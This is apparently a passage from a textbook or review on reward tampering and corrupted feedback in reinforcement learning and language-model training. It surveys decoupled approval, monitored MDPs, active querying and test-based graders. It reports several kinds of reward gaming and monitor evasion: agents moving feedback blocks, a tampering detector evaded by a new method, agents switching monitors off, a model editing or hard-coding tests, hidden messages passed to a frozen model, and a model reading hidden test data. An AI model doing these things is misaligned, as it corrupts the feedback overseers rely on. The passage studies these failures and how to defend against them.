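Kumar and colleagues built REALab to study agents that can physically interfere with their feedback. The agent moves around a simulated 3D world, which it sees in first person. Its feedback passes through a *register*, a pair of blocks, called the base and the offset, whose distance apart represents a number. If the agent moves the offset block, the next piece of feedback is wrong, whereas moving the base block makes all later feedback wrong.

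In the main task, Unlock Door, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each in a large room. It can also stand on a sensor to unlock a door with a large apple worth 10 behind it. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the agent earns the most by collecting the small ones first.

In these experiments, Uesato and colleagues used a trained agent's network, rather than people, to provide approval for the other agents. They had trained that agent with secure feedback, so its learning algorithm received the true rewards directly and not through the blocks. The approval for a query was the total reward the network predicted for that action, minus its average prediction for all actions. It included no deliberate penalty for tampering.

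An episode counted as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. The returns in the table are true rewards.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard RL with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning without importance weights | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
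| Approval policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard RL with secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure feedback had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate probably reflects accidental knocks. Decoupled policy gradients matched that rate. Decoupled Q-learning tampered twice as often, possibly because importance weights work less well with a neural network, although Uesato and colleagues don't rule out other explanations.

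Agents that learned from demonstrations performed badly with the blocks. Their return was 14.0 with secure feedback, but with feedback through the register, one version's return fell to about half of that and another's to about a quarter. The register stored each demonstrated action as a whole number, so a constant error turned it into a different action. The same error leaves approval usable because it raises every action's score equally.

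### What short-sightedness achieves and what decoupling adds

Decoupled approval changes two things about standard training. The agent maximises only its next piece of feedback, and it asks for feedback on a different action from the one it takes. The approval agents without decoupling make only the first change, so they help separate the two effects.

For Q-learning, switching from rewards to approval reduced tampering from 78% to 26%, and decoupling reduced it further to 12%. Like the agent trained on value advice, the approval agents tampered only when they came across a block during the task. With decoupling, the agent ignored the blocks even when it passed them.

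Short-sightedness may not explain all of the first drop. The approval came from a network that had already mastered the task, while the standard agent had to learn from rewards alone. The agent with secure feedback also learned from rewards and had the highest return, so learning that way was clearly possible. But the experiment doesn't show how much the approver's expertise helped.

The effect of decoupling is easier to isolate, because only the choice of query changes. For policy gradients, decoupling cut tampering from 18% to 6%, but the return rose only from 13.4 to 13.7. Returns varied by up to 1 between runs, so this rise could be due to chance. For Q-learning, the return rose by 2.4.

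On a second task, Seek-Avoid, decoupling made no clear difference. The agent had to collect some objects and avoid others, and this time Uesato and colleagues trained the approver to avoid tampering. All the approval agents, decoupled or not, tampered in 1–3% of episodes, compared with 68% for standard RL. With an approver that ignored tampering, both the approver and the agents that learned from it tampered often. Decoupling removes the benefit of a corrupt score, but it can't stop an agent from learning an action that the approver favours and that also happens to disturb the blocks.

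Uesato and colleagues also tested policy gradients on 1,000 randomly generated worlds with ten states and four actions each. The corruption was larger than the true rewards. The decoupled agent earned more than 80% of the approver's true return in every world, while the ordinary approval agent did so in 35%.

How much protection decoupling adds therefore depends on where the agent can tamper. If every opportunity to tamper is far from the best route through the task, a short-sighted agent will probably never reach one. The opportunities are less likely to be that far away when each action is large. A person would find it easier to approve "reorganise my inbox" than a single mouse movement, but that instruction could set off a long series of steps that includes altering the rating form. Short-sightedness gives little protection when the agent can tamper in a single action.

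Developers can also make a short-sighted agent far-sighted by accident. Krueger and colleagues used population-based training, which trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. In the game against a past self, this selection often favoured agents that cooperated, even though each agent learned only from its immediate reward. Moving the agents between copies of the environment largely fixed this, because an agent no longer benefited from its own earlier cooperation. This did not work well in a simulation of news recommendation.

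### A tampering detector that failed once the agent trained against it

Another approach is to detect tampering and penalise it. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise tampering from examples of agents that did and didn't tamper. They subtracted a penalty proportional to the predicted probability of tampering from the standard agent's reward, and ended the episode if that probability exceeded one half.

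In an advance test on a previously unseen standard agent, the detector caught every episode with tampering and ended 98% of all episodes. After the detector was added to the agent with secure feedback, tampering fell from 6% to 2%, and no false alarms ended an episode early.

The agent that trained against the detector on corruptible feedback still ended up tampering in 84% of episodes. In 46% of episodes it did so without being cut off. The detector failed to recognise its method, which was to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time. The usual method was to move one block straight to where it gave a high score.

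The initial test measured how well the detector recognised tampering by an agent that had never been penalised for it. Training then rewarded any behaviour that raised the score and escaped the detector, so the test was weak evidence of how the detector would perform later. A designer who watched only the detector's output could have mistaken this evasion for success.

Uesato and colleagues suggest combining detection with decoupled approval. The penalty would discourage tampering that the detector recognises, and with decoupled approval the agent would gain nothing from tampering that the detector misses. Designers can also keep the detector out of training, like the trading firm's yearly audit, and use it to decide whether to deploy the finished agent.

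### How far the experiments reach

Each result in REALab averages only two training runs, although Uesato and colleagues tested each trained agent on 5,000 episodes. Tampering rates differed by less than 3 percentage points between runs, so the 12-point effect of decoupling on policy gradients is unlikely to come from an unlucky run. The standard agent was much less stable, varying by 20 points across three runs.

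*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) provides more recent evidence on ordinary training. Agents given an extra reward, found by automated search, solved a small grid task in all 20 runs. When they also had an action that tampered with that reward, they solved it in only 4 of 20. The experiment did not include decoupled feedback, so it supports the claim that tampering disrupts learning but does not show whether decoupled feedback solves the problem.

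The amount of feedback needed is a practical obstacle. The approval agents trained for about 100 million steps, and a person giving one approval per second would need more than three years without a break to cover them all. Uesato and colleagues point to other approval-based methods that learned a bowling video game and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. Those tasks were easy, and the methods did not use decoupling.

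Decoupling also makes each approval harder to give. A person who judges the action taken can see what happened next, but for a different action they have to imagine what would have happened. They should also allow for the agent's mistakes, because a path along a cliff edge may be the best route for a perfect walker but a terrible one for an agent that still stumbles. The simulated approver based its judgements on what a trained agent would achieve, but Uesato and colleagues note that approval should ideally reflect what the current agent will do. To judge that way, a person would have to keep revising their standards as the agent improved.

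The agent in REALab also has an unusually easy time avoiding the blocks, since it doesn't need them to collect apples. An assistant can't avoid its user, and talking to the user may change what they approve of. Corruption is most likely to favour some queries over others in this situation. Uesato and colleagues say that their assumption doesn't strictly hold in REALab either. Decoupled approval therefore tolerated some departure from the assumption, but nobody measured how large that departure was.

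### Later uses of the idea

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) treats decoupled approval as a particularly pure form of *process-based* feedback, which judges individual actions instead of their outcome. The feedback on an action then cannot depend directly on what the action caused.

In a later experiment, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) used *MONA*, a method that combines short-sighted training with far-sighted approval. They based the approval on how well a separate, frozen model did after the agent's action, a setup they describe as conceptually related to decoupled approval. The agent learned to raise its score by passing hidden information to the frozen model. The experiment did not use an independently drawn query, so it doesn't test the algorithm of Uesato and colleagues, but it shows that approval calculated by trying out an action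 is no longer independent of that action.

Language models raise a similar difficulty even when the action being judged is never taken. *Alignment Tampering* examines training on human preferences, where people compare responses the model has written. If its biased responses are also better written, people may prefer them for their quality, and training then reinforces the bias. Sending one response and rating another would not solve this, because a rater has to read a response to judge it. The response can therefore influence its own rating even if the model never sends it to a user.

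## When the agent chooses what to ask

Decoupled approval draws each query at random from the agent's policy, so the agent doesn't choose which questions reach a person. In many tasks that would waste the person's time. The house robot, for example, learns more from one question about the shower than from a tenth question about the hallway. But if the agent selects its own queries, the designer has to consider how much of the person's time each query takes, what it reveals, and whether the agent can pick questions to get favourable answers.

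### Paying to see the reward

In *active reinforcement learning*, the agent chooses an action at each step and decides whether to observe the reward for it. Krueger, Evans and colleagues define this problem in *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020), first presented at a 2016 workshop. The agent earns every reward, observed or not, and its goal is to maximise the total reward minus a fixed amount c for each observation. One of their examples is a clinical trial, where the reward is a patient's outcome and measuring it takes an expensive test.

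It is hard to work out when an observation is worth the reward an agent gives up to make it. Suppose an agent plays two slot machines that return 1 or 0, and initially treats every win rate as equally likely. It has observed ten results from each machine. Machine A won six times and machine B four, so the agent's estimates are 7/12 ≈ 0.58 and 5/12 ≈ 0.42. One more win would raise B's estimate only to 6/13 ≈ 0.46, and one more loss would lower A's only to 7/13 ≈ 0.54. No single result can change which machine looks better, so an agent that considers one observation at a time will value it at zero and stop observing. But there is a 20% chance that B is the better machine, and over 1,000 further plays, knowing which machine is better would be worth about 20 points on average.

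Standard exploration strategies do not help either. An *optimistic* agent tries whichever option might still be best. Playing a machine and paying to watch is always worse by c than playing it without watching, so the agent never pays and never learns anything.

The cost also changes how fast regret grows. Telling apart two machines whose payout rates differ by Δ takes about 1/Δ² observations. In the ordinary problem, each play of the worse machine costs Δ, so finding out costs about 1/Δ, while never finding out could cost nΔ over n rounds. The two are equal at Δ = 1/√n, where both come to √n. In the active problem, each observation costs c however close the machines are, so finding out costs about c/Δ². This equals nΔ at Δ = (c/n)^(1/3), and the regret there is

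c^(1/3) × n^(2/3)

With a million rounds and c = 1, that is about 10,000 instead of 1,000. Krueger and colleagues give the same worst-case growth rates, n^(2/3) and √n.

They also show that the best strategy is to pay for observations for some rounds and then stop for good. If an observation isn't worth its cost now, it won't be worth it next round, because the agent will have learned nothing new and will have less time left to use the information. Their own rule estimates how many observations in a row it would take for the second-best machine to catch up with the best. The agent keeps observing only while those observations would cost less than a set multiple of what it expects to lose by committing now. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, this rule never quite beat the other methods, but its performance held up better across different query costs.

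In a task with many states, some rewards are not worth querying, however small the penalty for a query. Every game of chess starts from the same board, so a reward for that position can't affect any choice. Krueger and colleagues built a test world in which a long corridor splits only at the end, and only the last two states are worth a query. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes the opposite case, an early fork where every later reward bears on the first decision, so the agent should query everywhere. Only rewards require queries, so an agent can learn such layouts first and then query the rewards that affect its choices.

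All of this assumes that the rewards do not change and that the agent sees them correctly when it asks. An agent that has permanently stopped asking will not notice if either assumption later fails.

### A monitor that decides what the agent sees

Payment does not always buy an answer. The robot's owner may be out, or the camera may not cover the hallway. *Monitored MDPs* describe such cases with a separate process, the monitor, that determines whether the agent sees its reward. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, write a monitored MDP as

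M = ⟨S, A, r, p, f, γ⟩

Every state in S combines a state of the environment with a state of the monitor, such as "camera on", and every action in A likewise has two parts. The transition probabilities p cover both, and γ is the discount rate. There are two rewards in r. The environment reward Rᴱ measures how well the agent does the task, and the monitor reward Rᴹ usually represents the cost of monitoring. The monitor function f takes Rᴱ and the monitor's state and action, and returns either a number or a blank, written ⊥. The agent's goal is to maximise the expected value of

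Σ γᵗ (Rᴱₜ₊₁ + Rᴹₜ₊₁)

whether or not it sees Rᴱ. If a supervisor leaves the room, the feedback stops but the task stays the same.

The agent therefore has to decide how to treat a reward it doesn't observe. Suppose the house robot earns 1 for carrying a tray to the kitchen. On the direct route, its muddy wheels cross a white carpet, which gives a reward of −10. A detour is two steps longer and does no damage. On any step, the robot can switch on a camera to see its reward, at a penalty of 0.2. The table leaves out discounting.

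| Behaviour | Return if a blank counts as 0 | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Carpet, camera on for both steps | −9.4 | −9.4 |
| Carpet, camera on only in the kitchen | 0.8 | −9.2 |
| Detour, camera on only in the kitchen | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Detour, camera off | 0 | 1 |

A robot that counts blanks as zero gives the second and third rows the same value. With any discounting, it prefers the second because it reaches the kitchen sooner. It ends up asking to see only the rewards that raise its score, and it drives over the carpet with the camera off. It gives the best policy a value of zero because it would never see the reward.

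If the robot instead skips every update when the reward is blank, it learns only how to behave on camera. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) report in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* that both shortcuts can lead to poor policies, even for agents that use neural networks.

A better method is to learn a *reward model*. The agent averages the rewards it has seen for each environment state and action, and uses the average whenever it gets a blank instead of a reward. Once the robot has crossed the carpet on camera, it can apply the −10 to every later crossing, because the monitor doesn't affect the environment reward.

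The robot still has to look once, and optimism may prevent it. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates this with a corridor that has a small coin at the left end, a large coin at the right end and a button that gives a negative reward when pressed but makes the coins' rewards visible. An optimistic agent starts with equally high estimates for both coins. It goes to the left one, which is nearer, and sees no reward, so its estimate stays high and it keeps going left. It expects pressing the button only to lose reward, although that is the only way to discover that the right coin is worth more.

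Parisi and colleagues separate exploring from earning reward. Their agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state and picks the least-tried combination as a target. If log t divided by the target's count exceeds a threshold, where t is the number of steps so far, the agent heads for the target. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value. As the counts grow, the agent explores less and less often but never stops.

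### When the monitor never shows some rewards

Three conditions together are enough for an agent to learn the best policy:

- It can get from any combination of state and action to any other.
- For every environment reward, there is at least one situation in which the monitor will eventually show it.
- The monitor is *truthful*, so it shows either the true reward or a blank.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling call a monitored MDP *solvable* if a single policy is optimal for every reward function the agent cannot rule out. Otherwise it is *unsolvable*, which can happen when the monitor always hides one important reward. In the extreme case, called *hopeless*, every policy might be optimal, for example because the monitor shows only blanks.

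For unsolvable cases, Kazemipour and colleagues use a *minimax* goal. The agent assumes that any reward it can never see has the lowest possible value, then finds the best policy on that assumption. In their illustration, the agent can go up to some gold bars, right to a snake, or left to something it will never observe. A minimax agent goes to the gold, even if a more valuable treasure chest lies to the left.

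Assuming the worst too early would stop the agent from looking at all. Their algorithm therefore alternates between two kinds of episode. In *observe* episodes, the agent earns an internal bonus for trying to see rewards it has never seen, and the bonus shrinks with each failed attempt. In *optimise* episodes, it assumes the worst about anything still unseen. They prove that, with high probability, the number of steps on which the agent's policy is more than ε worse than the minimax policy is at most on the order of

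|S| |A| H / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ)

where H is the length of an episode and ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward. If a working monitor shows the reward 5% of the time instead of always, the bound is 20 times larger. They also show that, for a simpler problem, no algorithm could essentially improve on the dependence on 1/ρ.

In one test by Kazemipour and colleagues, the agent has to reach a treasure worth 1 while avoiding cells that carry a hidden penalty of −10. Their algorithm learned to avoid these cells even with a monitor that worked only 5% of the time. The earlier algorithm by Parisi and colleagues kept entering them because it never revised its random initial estimate of their value. Kazemipour and colleagues acknowledge that a pessimistic initial estimate would have solved this in the long run. Across 48 benchmark tasks, their algorithm did better than the earlier one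 on 43 and about equally well on the other five.

Counting visits works only if the number of states is small. Mohammedalamen and Bowling use a neural network as the reward model, so the agent can apply what it learned in monitored states to states where it never sees a reward. They test this on a simulated robot that waters eight plants on a grid of 100 squares, earning 1 for watering a dry plant and −1 for watering a wet one. With the network, the agent learned near-optimal policies even in some environments classed as unsolvable when each state is treated separately.

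This works if unmonitored states resemble monitored ones in the ways that affect the reward. A robot that has learned to water ferns under supervision might also water a cactus in a room without a camera. Mohammedalamen and Bowling call such mistakes *overgeneralisation*. To reduce it, they train several reward models, which tend to disagree about unfamiliar states. At each update, the algorithm samples N models and improves the policy's average result on the k models where it does worst. A small k relative to N makes the agent more cautious. When k = N, the algorithm averages over all the sampled models and takes no account of their disagreement.

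### A silent channel and a corrupt one

Missing readings are much easier to handle than corrupted ones, because a truthful monitor never misleads the agent. In the earlier example with ten rooms, two readings could be wrong, and in the worst case the agent settled in a room worth 0.1 when another was worth 1. If those two rooms show a blank instead, the other eight readings, from 0.2 to 0.9, are certainly right. An agent that assumes the worst about the blank rooms settles in the room worth 0.9 and loses 0.1 per step. It knows that it cannot be losing more, since no room is worth more than 1.

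The monitor function f could return any number, as a corruption function can. Kazemipour and colleagues assume truthfulness to exclude cases such as a monitor that always returns 0. Their guarantees therefore do not cover the example of the house robot's shower, where f would return 1 and the reward model would treat that value as the true reward.

Designers can sometimes replace corrupted rewards with missing ones. For example, a sensor that can detect that it is wet can return a blank instead of a number. The method for spiky corruption does much the same with suspicious readings.

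Missing rewards can also give an agent a reason to tamper with its sensor if it handles them badly. An agent that counts a missing reward as zero gains by breaking its sensor before every penalty. It would gain nothing by doing so if it instead assumed the lowest possible reward, because a missing reward would then never count for more than an observed one.

### Asking before acting

The agents so far have to reach a state before they can learn its reward, which is a poor way to learn that a state is dangerous. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, have people judge behaviour that has not happened. Their method, ReQueST, has three stages:

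1. The system collects data on how the environment works, without any feedback from people. It uses the data to train a *generative model*, which can produce plausible starting states and predict what follows from each action.
2. It uses this model to make up sequences of behaviour. A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and several neural networks learn to predict the labels. The system repeats this until the person is satisfied with the predictions.
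3. It deploys an agent that plans with the learned rewards.

Each hypothetical τ maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how useful the question would be, p is the probability of τ under the generative model, and λ sets how much realism counts. Reddy and colleagues use four versions of J, which look for different kinds of behaviour:

- behaviour on which the networks disagree
- behaviour with a high predicted reward
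- behaviour with a low predicted reward
- behaviour unlike anything the person has labelled so far

Searching for behaviour with high predicted reward can expose reward gaming before any agent has learned it. If a reward model overvalued the lagoon in the boat race, the search could produce a boat that circles there, which the person would label as bad. Searching for low predicted reward tests whether the model correctly identifies what is unsafe, and supplies examples that ordinary behaviour rarely contains.

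Reddy and colleagues tested the safety of ReQueST on a flat map with a goal in the lower left and a trap in the upper right. During training, the agent started in the lower left, so it almost never encountered the trap. In the test, it started in the upper right and had to get round the trap to reach the goal. ReQueST learned to recognise all the unsafe states without entering any while it asked its questions, and its agent never entered one in the test. Two comparison methods could ask only about behaviour from the training environment. They never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

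Reddy and colleagues designed this test so that real behaviour would miss the trap, and they call the result unsurprising. ReQueST also did better in a car-racing game, mostly because the comparison methods asked about a narrower range of situations and rarely about unsafe ones. Training and test started in the same way in that game, so this result is better evidence that the questions themselves were more useful.

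The method moves much of the difficulty into the generative model, which must be able to depict a trap before the system can ask about one. The model can learn this from random exploration, but then the system may enter unsafe states in the first stage. Reddy and colleagues reply that developers can reuse one generative model for many tasks, so they don't have to repeat the exploration for each, or train it on safe demonstrations and records of past failures. Neither remedy helps with a danger missing from the data. If no record shows an assistant altering its rating form, the system is unlikely to ask about it.

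The hypotheticals also have to make sense to the person. On the map, the method worked best when λ was 0, which let the system place the agent anywhere, including inside the trap. In the car-racing game, it worked best when the system used only sequences that were possible under the generative model, since people can find unrealistic images hard to judge. The right setting of λ therefore depends on how far the real task will differ from the training data, which a developer may not know.

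In these experiments, simulated users gave all the answers, labelling every step by the true reward function. They never misread an image or tired of the questions. The results show that an agent can learn more from each of an accurate judge's answers by choosing its hypotheticals well, but the experiments did not test how accurate people would be.

### Choosing whom to ask

The agent in ReQueST starts acting only after the questions have ended. An agent that learns its reward function while it acts can choose questions whose answers will make its work easier. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* uses the example of a child choosing a career. The child can ask either parent, and that parent's answer decides which career is rewarded. Banking has a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker", and medicine has a reward of 1 if the answer is "doctor", because the example assumes that banking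 is the easier way to earn reward.

Let h be everything that happens, including the answer, and P(R | h) the probability that the child ends up with reward function R after h. A child who wants to do well by whatever it will have learned chooses the policy π with the highest value of

V(π) = Σ P(h | π) Σ P(R | h) R(h)

where the first sum runs over histories and the second over reward functions. Suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". Asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father 1, so the child asks its mother. It learns nothing, since it knew both answers already. Its choice of question only sets the standard by which it will score itself.

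This preference can be strong enough to make the child worse off by every standard. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. But if banking is right, asking her gives 9 instead of 10, and if medicine is right, it gives 0 instead of 1.

A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's policy can change the average reward function it expects to learn, and *unriggable* if no policy can. It is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment determine the reward function, or at least its probabilities, and the agent's actions only help it discover those facts. Formally, there must be probabilities P(R | μ) for each possible environment μ such that, for every history h,

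P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over environments. Whether the child's rule passes depends on what the child believes about its parents.

| Belief before asking | Average result of asking the mother | Average result of asking the father | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| She will say "banker" and he will say "doctor" | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
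| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Uninfluenceable |

In the second row, the child can't shift the average by choosing which parent to ask, but the choice still matters when the parents disagree. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the facts about this world fixed the career, it would have to be banking, because asking the mother leads to banking, and also medicine, because asking the father leads to medicine. It can't be both, so the process is influenceable.

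Both parents in this example say what they think, and the child hears them correctly, so no answer is corrupt. A designer could therefore secure every step between the question and the answer, and the agent could still steer what it learns.

### How the convenient answer wins

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* tests the same rule on a small grid, with money one square north of the agent, a stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. If the agent asks nobody, its reward function stays an even mixture of the two possible reward functions. The standard agent maximises V. A counterfactual agent treats the mother's answer as correct whether or not it asks her, because the fixed policy that defines its reward function goes straight to her. Her answer is also the true standard in the table.

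| What the agent believes | What the standard agent does | Return it expects | Its true return | Counterfactual agent's true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, then follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

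In the first row, the standard agent makes a pointless trip to hear an answer it already knows. In the second, it knows that either parent would say "doctor", but it avoids asking because half the reward for the money is worth more to it than the full reward for the stethoscope. In the third, it asks the father only because he is nearer. When the parents disagree, it collects the wrong object and scores −0.3, lowering its average to 2.45.

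Avoiding a question is the easiest of these failures to overlook, because it leaves no misleading question or altered answer in the logs. The personal assistant might suspect that its user would object to a shortcut, and so never ask about it.

### What the two conditions guarantee

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because actions that only reveal facts can't change what the agent expects to find on average. The reverse isn't always true, as the example of the parents who may disagree shows. But for any unriggable process, one can construct a larger set of possible environments and an uninfluenceable process with the same average reward function after every history. An agent that maximises V would behave identically under both processes.

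This equivalence holds mathematically, but it offers limited reassurance because the constructed process can need reward functions that no parent asked for. In the second row of the parents example, when both parents say "banker", the reward function is 1.5 times the banker's reward minus 0.5 times the doctor's.

An unriggable process can even let an agent reverse its intended goal. Suppose a coin flip decides which side an agent plays in a game of chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping sides. Each side is still 50% likely to be the one whose win is rewarded, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the swap, because it is then rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

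Counterfactuals can make any learning process uninfluenceable. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* compares three instructions to maximise a reward function written in an envelope. If somebody wrote the function an hour ago, the agent can't affect it. If the agent has to maximise whatever function the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the function itself. If it has to maximise the function the envelope would have contained had the agent never been switched on, it gains nothing by writing a message, because the message isn't evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

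This protection requires designers to settle a great deal in advance, because a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers also have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine to apply them. In the grid, the mother's answer counts as correct only because the fixed policy sends the agent to her, so if she is wrong, the counterfactual agent will be wrong too.

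### Who asks and when the answers count

A designer using these models has to decide who selects the queries, whether the agent's objective includes them, and whether people answer before the agent acts.

| Design | Who selects the query | Effect of queries on the agent's objective | When the agent gets the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active reinforcement learning | The agent | Each one costs c | After the action |
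| Monitored MDP | The agent, as far as the monitor allows | The monitor reward, often a cost | After the action, if at all |
| ReQueST | A separate search for useful questions | None | Before deployment |
| Child asking a parent | The agent | The answer sets the reward function | While it is acting |

Penalizing the agent for queries saves people's time, but it also gives the agent a reason to end its own supervision. In the treasure task of Kazemipour and colleagues, the agent loses 0.2 reward for each monitored step, and the best policy switches the monitor off on the way to the treasure. This is harmless if the agent already knows the rewards, but if its reward model is wrong, it has switched off the only source of correction. Parisi and colleagues note that the monitor reward need not be negative, so a designer could set it to zero and limit the number of queries separately, which would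 leave the agent nothing to gain from unused queries.

Letting the answer set the agent's reward function is riskier, because the agent then benefits more from some answers than others. A designer can avoid this by having a separate process choose questions based on what they would reveal, as ReQueST does. That process may look for behaviour with a high predicted reward, but it isn't rewarded when the person agrees with the prediction.

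Collecting all the answers before the agent acts removes its chance to steer them, but it also means the agent can't ask about surprises. A compromise is to work in rounds, with questions between rounds and a fixed reward function within each. This protects the answers only if the agent's objective is limited to the current round's work, scored by the current reward function. With weekly rounds, an assistant that plans for next month has a reason to influence next week's answers.

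## The feedback channel in language-model training

When developers train language models on tasks such as repairing software or filling in spreadsheets, a *grader* scores each attempt. The grader may be a program, another model or a person. In corrupt feedback MDP terms, the grader is the feedback function δ, and the query is the attempt the model has just made.

The state has to include everything that can change the score. For a model that repairs software, this means the files it can edit, the tools it can run and any logs the grader will read. If a person gives the score, the state also includes what that person believes about the attempt, because they usually see only part of it.

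| Grader | Wrong score without interference | Wrong score through interference |
|---|---|---|
| A set of software tests | A faulty program passes because the tests are few | The model edits the tests |
| A language model with a list of criteria (a *rubric*) | A wrong answer happens to meet the criteria | The answer contains instructions to the grader, which change its verdict |
| A person | They sincerely approve of a flattering answer | The model hides an error from them |

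The middle column shows violations of the accurate feedback assumption, and the right-hand column shows violations of the secure feedback assumption. Both count as corruption in Everitt and colleagues' broad sense.

### A coding task with writable tests

Suppose a program's function for splitting a restaurant bill loses a cent whenever the total doesn't divide evenly. A developer asks a model to fix it. The reward is 1 if all the tests stored with the program pass at the end, and 0 otherwise. The model can edit every file, including the tests.

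| What the model does | Does the function work? | Would the original tests pass? | Do the tests pass as the model left them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the function | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tries to fix it and fails | No | No | No |
| Writes in the answers for the bills used in the tests | No | Yes | Yes |
| Changes the tests to accept the lost cent | No | No | Yes |

The reward depends only on the last column. A model that hard-codes the answers exploits a weak grader, since the original tests would accept a function that fails on every bill they don't include. If the model changes the tests instead, it alters the grader. The original tests would have returned 0, and the corruption function turns this into 1.

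In an invented example, 20 of 100 early attempts fix the function, 75 fail honestly, 2 write in the answers and 3 change the tests. The average reward is 0.25, and a method such as GRPO compares each attempt with that average. The 95 honest attempts earn 20/95 ≈ 0.21 on average, about 0.04 below the overall average, while each shortcut earns 0.75 above it. Training still reinforces the successful fixes, but overall it pushes the model away from trying to fix the function.

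### The same task with the tests out of reach

The developer can keep a copy of the original tests on another machine. When the model has finished, a script copies only the function to that machine and runs the tests there. Changing the tests in the program's folder then earns no reward, but writing the expected answers into the function still does. To stop that, the developer can add tests with bills that the model has never seen.

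The table gives each behaviour's average reward minus the average of all 100 attempts.

| Grader | Honest attempts | Writing in the answers | Changing the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the model can edit | −0.04 | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| Original tests on another machine | −0.01 | +0.78 | −0.22 |
| Hidden tests on another machine | +0.01 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

In this example, moving the tests to where the model cannot edit them stops the tampering but leaves training slightly biased against honest work. Training favors honest attempts only when the tests are also hidden from the model.

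A developer has to prevent a model from reading hidden tests and answers, as well as from altering the grader. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes gained access to hidden information during an evaluation. In one case the model submitted code that revealed information about a hidden set of tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Neither case involved altering the grader.

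The separation also depends on the software that confines the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites the July 2026 incident involving the company Hugging Face as a reason not to rely only on sandboxes (restricted computing environments). OpenAI now considers it responsible to train its frontier models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the restructured system.

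Preventing the model from changing any tests would also exclude some legitimate work. Programmers often have to correct a faulty test or write tests for a new feature. These tasks require changing part of the feedback mechanism, so the developer needs a way to grade the tests themselves.

### Graders that come with the task

The current market for training tasks blurs the division between the environment designer, who sets the task, and the agent designer, who chooses the feedback. Barber and Denain collected accounts from 18 people at environment startups and AI developers for the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI. They describe a task as an instruction and a grader that determines how far the model has carried it out. Companies sell these tasks with the *environment* the model works in, such as a code repository or a copy of a spreadsheet program.

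Specialised startups build many of the training environments, as do companies such as Surge and Mercor, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data. AI developers also have their own teams build environments, to keep training priorities confidential and to avoid paying a supplier's margin.

Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, according to several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed. Exclusive deals cost about four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. The company Mechanize estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, so a bad grader can waste more money than the task cost.

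The interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores in unintended ways, as the most important sign of quality. One researcher gave the examples of a model searching for a published solution and a model looking up later versions of the code it is supposed to repair. A founder said that checking a grader for such shortcuts takes many rounds of revision.

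Builders also check that a task is possible. They may have another expert solve it without seeing the answer, or require at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts by a model. These checks don't show that the grader is sound. If a model hard-codes the answers on 2% of attempts, an impossible task will look difficult but solvable. A human solution that passes doesn't show that the grader would reject wrong solutions. Someone still has to examine the attempts that passed.

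Writing a grader often takes different knowledge from breaking it. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, an environment builder compares a rubric to the criteria a professor would write for grading an essay. In one example, the model has to answer a legal question about a shipping company's maximum liability using a collection of simulated documents. A lawyer can list what a correct answer should contain, but may not foresee the wrong answers a model will find that meet the same criteria.

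Barber and Denain's sources make or buy these products, and the article gives no figure for how often graders fail. It does show that the seller of a task commonly supplies both the intended goal and the signal meant to represent it, so a developer who accepts both lets the seller choose the feedback function.

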